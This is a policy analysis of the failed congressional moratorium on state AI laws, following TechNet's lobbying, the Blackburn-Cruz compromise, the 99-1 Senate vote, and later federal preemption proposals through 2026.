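TechNet said a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. Representative Obernolte, who supported the moratorium as a stopgap, told a House hearing in March that Congress had limited time to solve the problem "before the states get too far ahead". Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed the state's AI Act, also supported suspending state AI laws for several years while Congress worked on a national replacement, according to the think tank AEI.

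This worry has some precedent. A federal privacy bill stalled in 2022 partly because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had. Members of Congress have a reason to resist a national law that is weaker than a state law their constituents value.

Opponents also cited privacy, but as a reason not to make states wait. In Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the 260 legislators pointed to "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, told Obsolete in 2024 that the state had passed its privacy law in 2018 despite the same warnings about a patchwork, and that Congress still had not passed a national one six years later.

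But the history of privacy law also counts against the claim that state laws push Congress to act. By Zweifel-Keegan's count, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws by May 2025, and there was still no federal one, even though the state laws may have made a national law more attractive to companies.

The moratorium would probably have made companies less willing to compromise. In March, TechNet was prepared to accept some federal requirements along with preemption. The moratorium would have given companies ten years of relief from state laws and required nothing in return. A federal AI law would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate, so senators who wanted no regulation could have blocked it and left the ban in place. Wiener complained that companies often tell states to leave an issue to Congress and then make it impossible for Congress to act.

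Supporters liked to cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but it gives little reason to expect that a pause would lead to a federal law. Congress passed the act in 1998 with a three-year moratorium and made it permanent in 2016. Frazier and Thierer wrote approvingly that Congress had put no new tax regime in its place. If that was the model, supporters could consider a pause on state AI laws successful even if Congress never passed a federal one.

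Obernolte told a technology conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Three months later, the House passed a bill that preempted state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Work on a federal law continued without the moratorium. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years. The draft met similar resistance. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) announced a letter against it from legislators in 42 states.

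## The 99–1 vote and TechNet's position since

After the parliamentarian cleared the moratorium, Senate opponents had to win a vote to remove it. An amendment fails on a tie, as one on school vouchers did that night, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed at least four Republican votes.

Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans already had doubts about the moratorium because they valued their own states' AI laws and objected to putting popular broadband grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn was one of the most prominent. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation. On 18 June she and Cantwell held an online discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State about the harm a ten-year ban could do, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation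 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

### The five-year compromise

Late on Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz released a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five (Congressional Record, 2025). The ban still applied only to states that took a share of the new $500 million and still covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems.

The exceptions changed more. Under the House text, a law was exempt only if its main purpose was to help people adopt AI and it imposed no special requirements on AI. The compromise required only one of these, with the same limits on fees. An ordinary privacy statute could therefore qualify even if legislators had passed it for some other purpose. The compromise also gave examples of generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive business practices, child safety online, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image,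 voice or likeness.

But the amendment added a requirement that these laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems. It didn't define "undue" or "disproportionate," so courts would have had to work out what they meant.

TechNet applauded the compromise on 30 June. Moore described it as a pause on "state AI model development legislation" that would give Congress a chance to advance a national framework. Like the fact sheet three days earlier, this description left out the many laws on AI use that the measure would have covered. Moore didn't mention the burden test, which was the critics' main complaint.

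On the same day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) asked senators to remove the moratorium altogether. The signatories included Common Sense Media, several musicians' and songwriters' groups, and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that the burden test would undo the new exceptions, because states had passed many of their recent laws to address new problems created by AI, and those laws therefore burden AI "by design". Their example was the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee wrote in response to AI voice cloning. Much of the cost of complying with it falls on AI companies, and a court could find that disproportionate.

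The coalition was too confident about this. A court could also have read "disproportionate" as out of proportion to the law's purpose, and the compromise listed likeness laws among those it was meant to protect. The coalition also said that states would have to prove their laws passed the test, but the text didn't put the burden of proof on either side. Still, companies would have had a new argument against almost any state law that affects AI, and a state might have had to spend years in court defending its law.

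The coalition also doubted that the compromise would end the patchwork of state laws. The amendment reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements, which left less than $10 million per state on average. A state with a healthy budget could turn the money down to keep its AI laws. If California and New York had done so, companies would still have had to follow their rules, and TechNet would have gained little of the uniformity it wanted.

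Cantwell's office collected more objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media complained that the two senators had developed the new language without its input, a serious problem for a compromise meant to satisfy child-safety advocates. The National Conference of State Legislatures repeated its opposition. The Consumer Federation of America thought the senators had made the provision worse for the public. That criticism seems overstated, at least compared with the House text, since the compromise would have lasted half as long and had broader exceptions for general laws.

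Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She did not object to preemption in principle, but said Congress first had to pass an online privacy framework and legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on online platforms' duties to minors. TechNet also wanted federal legislation, but it wanted state laws paused first.

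### The vote

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn then offered the same amendment with Cantwell. The Congressional Record names only those two as sponsors, while Inside Privacy also credits Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The amendment's operative text was "Strike section 40012", which removed the $500 million along with the moratorium.

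The amendment came up during a 27-hour series of votes on the budget bill. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's log of the session, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). He withdrew the compromise and said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. It began at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted the amendment 99–1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

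Cruz voted with the 99, so the count doesn't measure how many senators opposed preemption. After the compromise fell through, the ten-year version was still in the bill, and its sponsor had just proposed removing it. Senators who supported the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it. Tillis did so anyway, then voted against the whole bill later that day.

What senators said and did beforehand is a better guide to firm opposition than the final vote. All 47 Democrats and independents very probably opposed the moratorium. Blackburn and Collins bring the total to 49, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had said publicly that he wanted the provision out, brings it to 50. Axios gave no head count, but its report suggests that other Republicans had similar doubts. Firm opposition was therefore probably in the low fifties, which would have been just enough to remove the ten-year moratorium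 but far fewer than the 99 senators who voted to remove it.

The Senate never voted on the compromise, which may well have passed with Blackburn's support. Cruz needed 50 votes plus the vice president's tie-breaker to pass it, so after losing Blackburn and Collins he could lose only one more Republican. He told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side hadn't backed out.

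### Why the moratorium failed

Cruz blamed the defeat on "outside interests", including China, Democratic politicians such as Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups and "radical left-wing groups". He gave no evidence that China had any part in it. Outside pressure probably did matter, since Blackburn gave up the deal after child-safety and artists' groups had rejected it. But Cruz left out the opponents Republican senators would have found hardest to ignore, including 17 Republican governors and, according to Cantwell's release on the vote, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

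Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", and pointed to bills on privacy and AI imitation that had never passed. States had acted in the meantime, and she thought it wrong to stop them. Her argument against the pause relied on the lack of a federal law, which TechNet had cited in support of it.

News reports offered two further explanations. News From The States reported that the provision had become less and less popular with state and federal lawmakers since its introduction. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, some conservative Republicans were reluctant to support the budget bill while it contained the moratorium, so removing it made their votes easier to get. That is plausible, because the Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican vote against the bill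 would have defeated it.

These accounts are mostly compatible. As opposition grew among Republicans, the moratorium came to depend on a compromise that needed Blackburn's support. When she withdrew, the pressure to finish the budget bill probably made the defeat nearly unanimous rather than close.

TechNet was one of many groups and people on the losing side. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and for two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. It named Microsoft and Meta among the large companies that had made the measure their top priority.

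### TechNet after the vote

After Congress passed the bill, TechNet issued a statement with "Major Wins" in its heading. The wins all concerned tax: support for startups, incentives for research and development, encouragement for advanced manufacturing, and less tax reporting. TechNet also mentioned two letters, of 10 March and 8 May, that set out its tax agenda before the House passed the bill. The statement did not mention the moratorium, and TechNet does not appear to have commented separately on the Senate vote.

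The effort to preempt state laws continued after the defeat. Inside Privacy reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it. TechNet also kept asking for a national standard, although it did not always say explicitly what should happen to state laws.

In September 2025, Cruz released an AI policy framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations but would leave state laws alone. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including TechNet, Meta and Microsoft. TechNet thanked Cruz for his leadership but said nothing about preemption.

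Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that by mid-November, Republicans in Congress were again looking for support for language to preempt state AI laws. A few days later, Morning Consult ran another survey for TechNet. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71 percent of 1,978 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development to 50 state policies when first asked, and 75 percent did when asked again. As in June, TechNet publicized the second answer. The survey still didn't ask about a moratorium.

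In its summary, TechNet also changed the meaning of one result. It wrote that 68 percent of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which are much narrower.

In a new question, Morning Consult asked who should make the decision about AI laws, and 49 percent chose Congress, 17 percent the president and 14 percent someone else. The rest had no opinion. President Trump acted next, signing an executive order on 11 December that assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws were "onerous" would also lose access to part of the BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order did not replace the state laws it targeted with federal requirements for AI companies. TechNet still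 welcomed it as "an important step" but said Congress also needed to act.

### The later proposals for a federal law

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". TechNet thanked the administration and said it wanted a federal law that would focus on high-risk uses and national security, let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for trustworthy AI, and prevent a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

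This did pair preemption with an outline of federal rules, but it was vague about what companies would have to do, because NIST's standards are usually voluntary and TechNet didn't say whether these would be binding. TechNet had left the same question open in its March 2025 comment.

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was much more specific. It would ban state laws about model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state could not, for example, require companies to test models before release. But it could still regulate how people use AI, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, so Utah's chatbot disclosure rule would probably have survived.

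The draft came closest of all these proposals to TechNet's request of March 2025. It limited the pause to laws on model development, left states room to regulate uses, and combined the pause with federal requirements. Yet the association said only that the draft "should help advance the long-overdue conversation" and that it looked forward to taking part. TechNet had been much warmer about the five-year compromise, which covered far more state laws and imposed no safety requirements on AI developers. The difference may not mean much, since sponsors expect a discussion draft to change and an association has reason to wait for the final text. TechNet's members may also have disagreed about the new requirements.

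In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements including independent audits, incident reporting and risk management plans. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several of the same areas. TechNet called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the new bill as a further step in the discussion, but again did not endorse the text.

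The bill has since moved away from what TechNet wanted. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Companies would have one national minimum to meet but could still face stricter rules in some states. TechNet does not seem to have said whether it would accept this. In an undated fact sheet on a proposed federal standard, TechNet asked for "carefully crafted preemption provisions", which could describe many arrangements.

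Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still moving ahead with their own AI rules in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.
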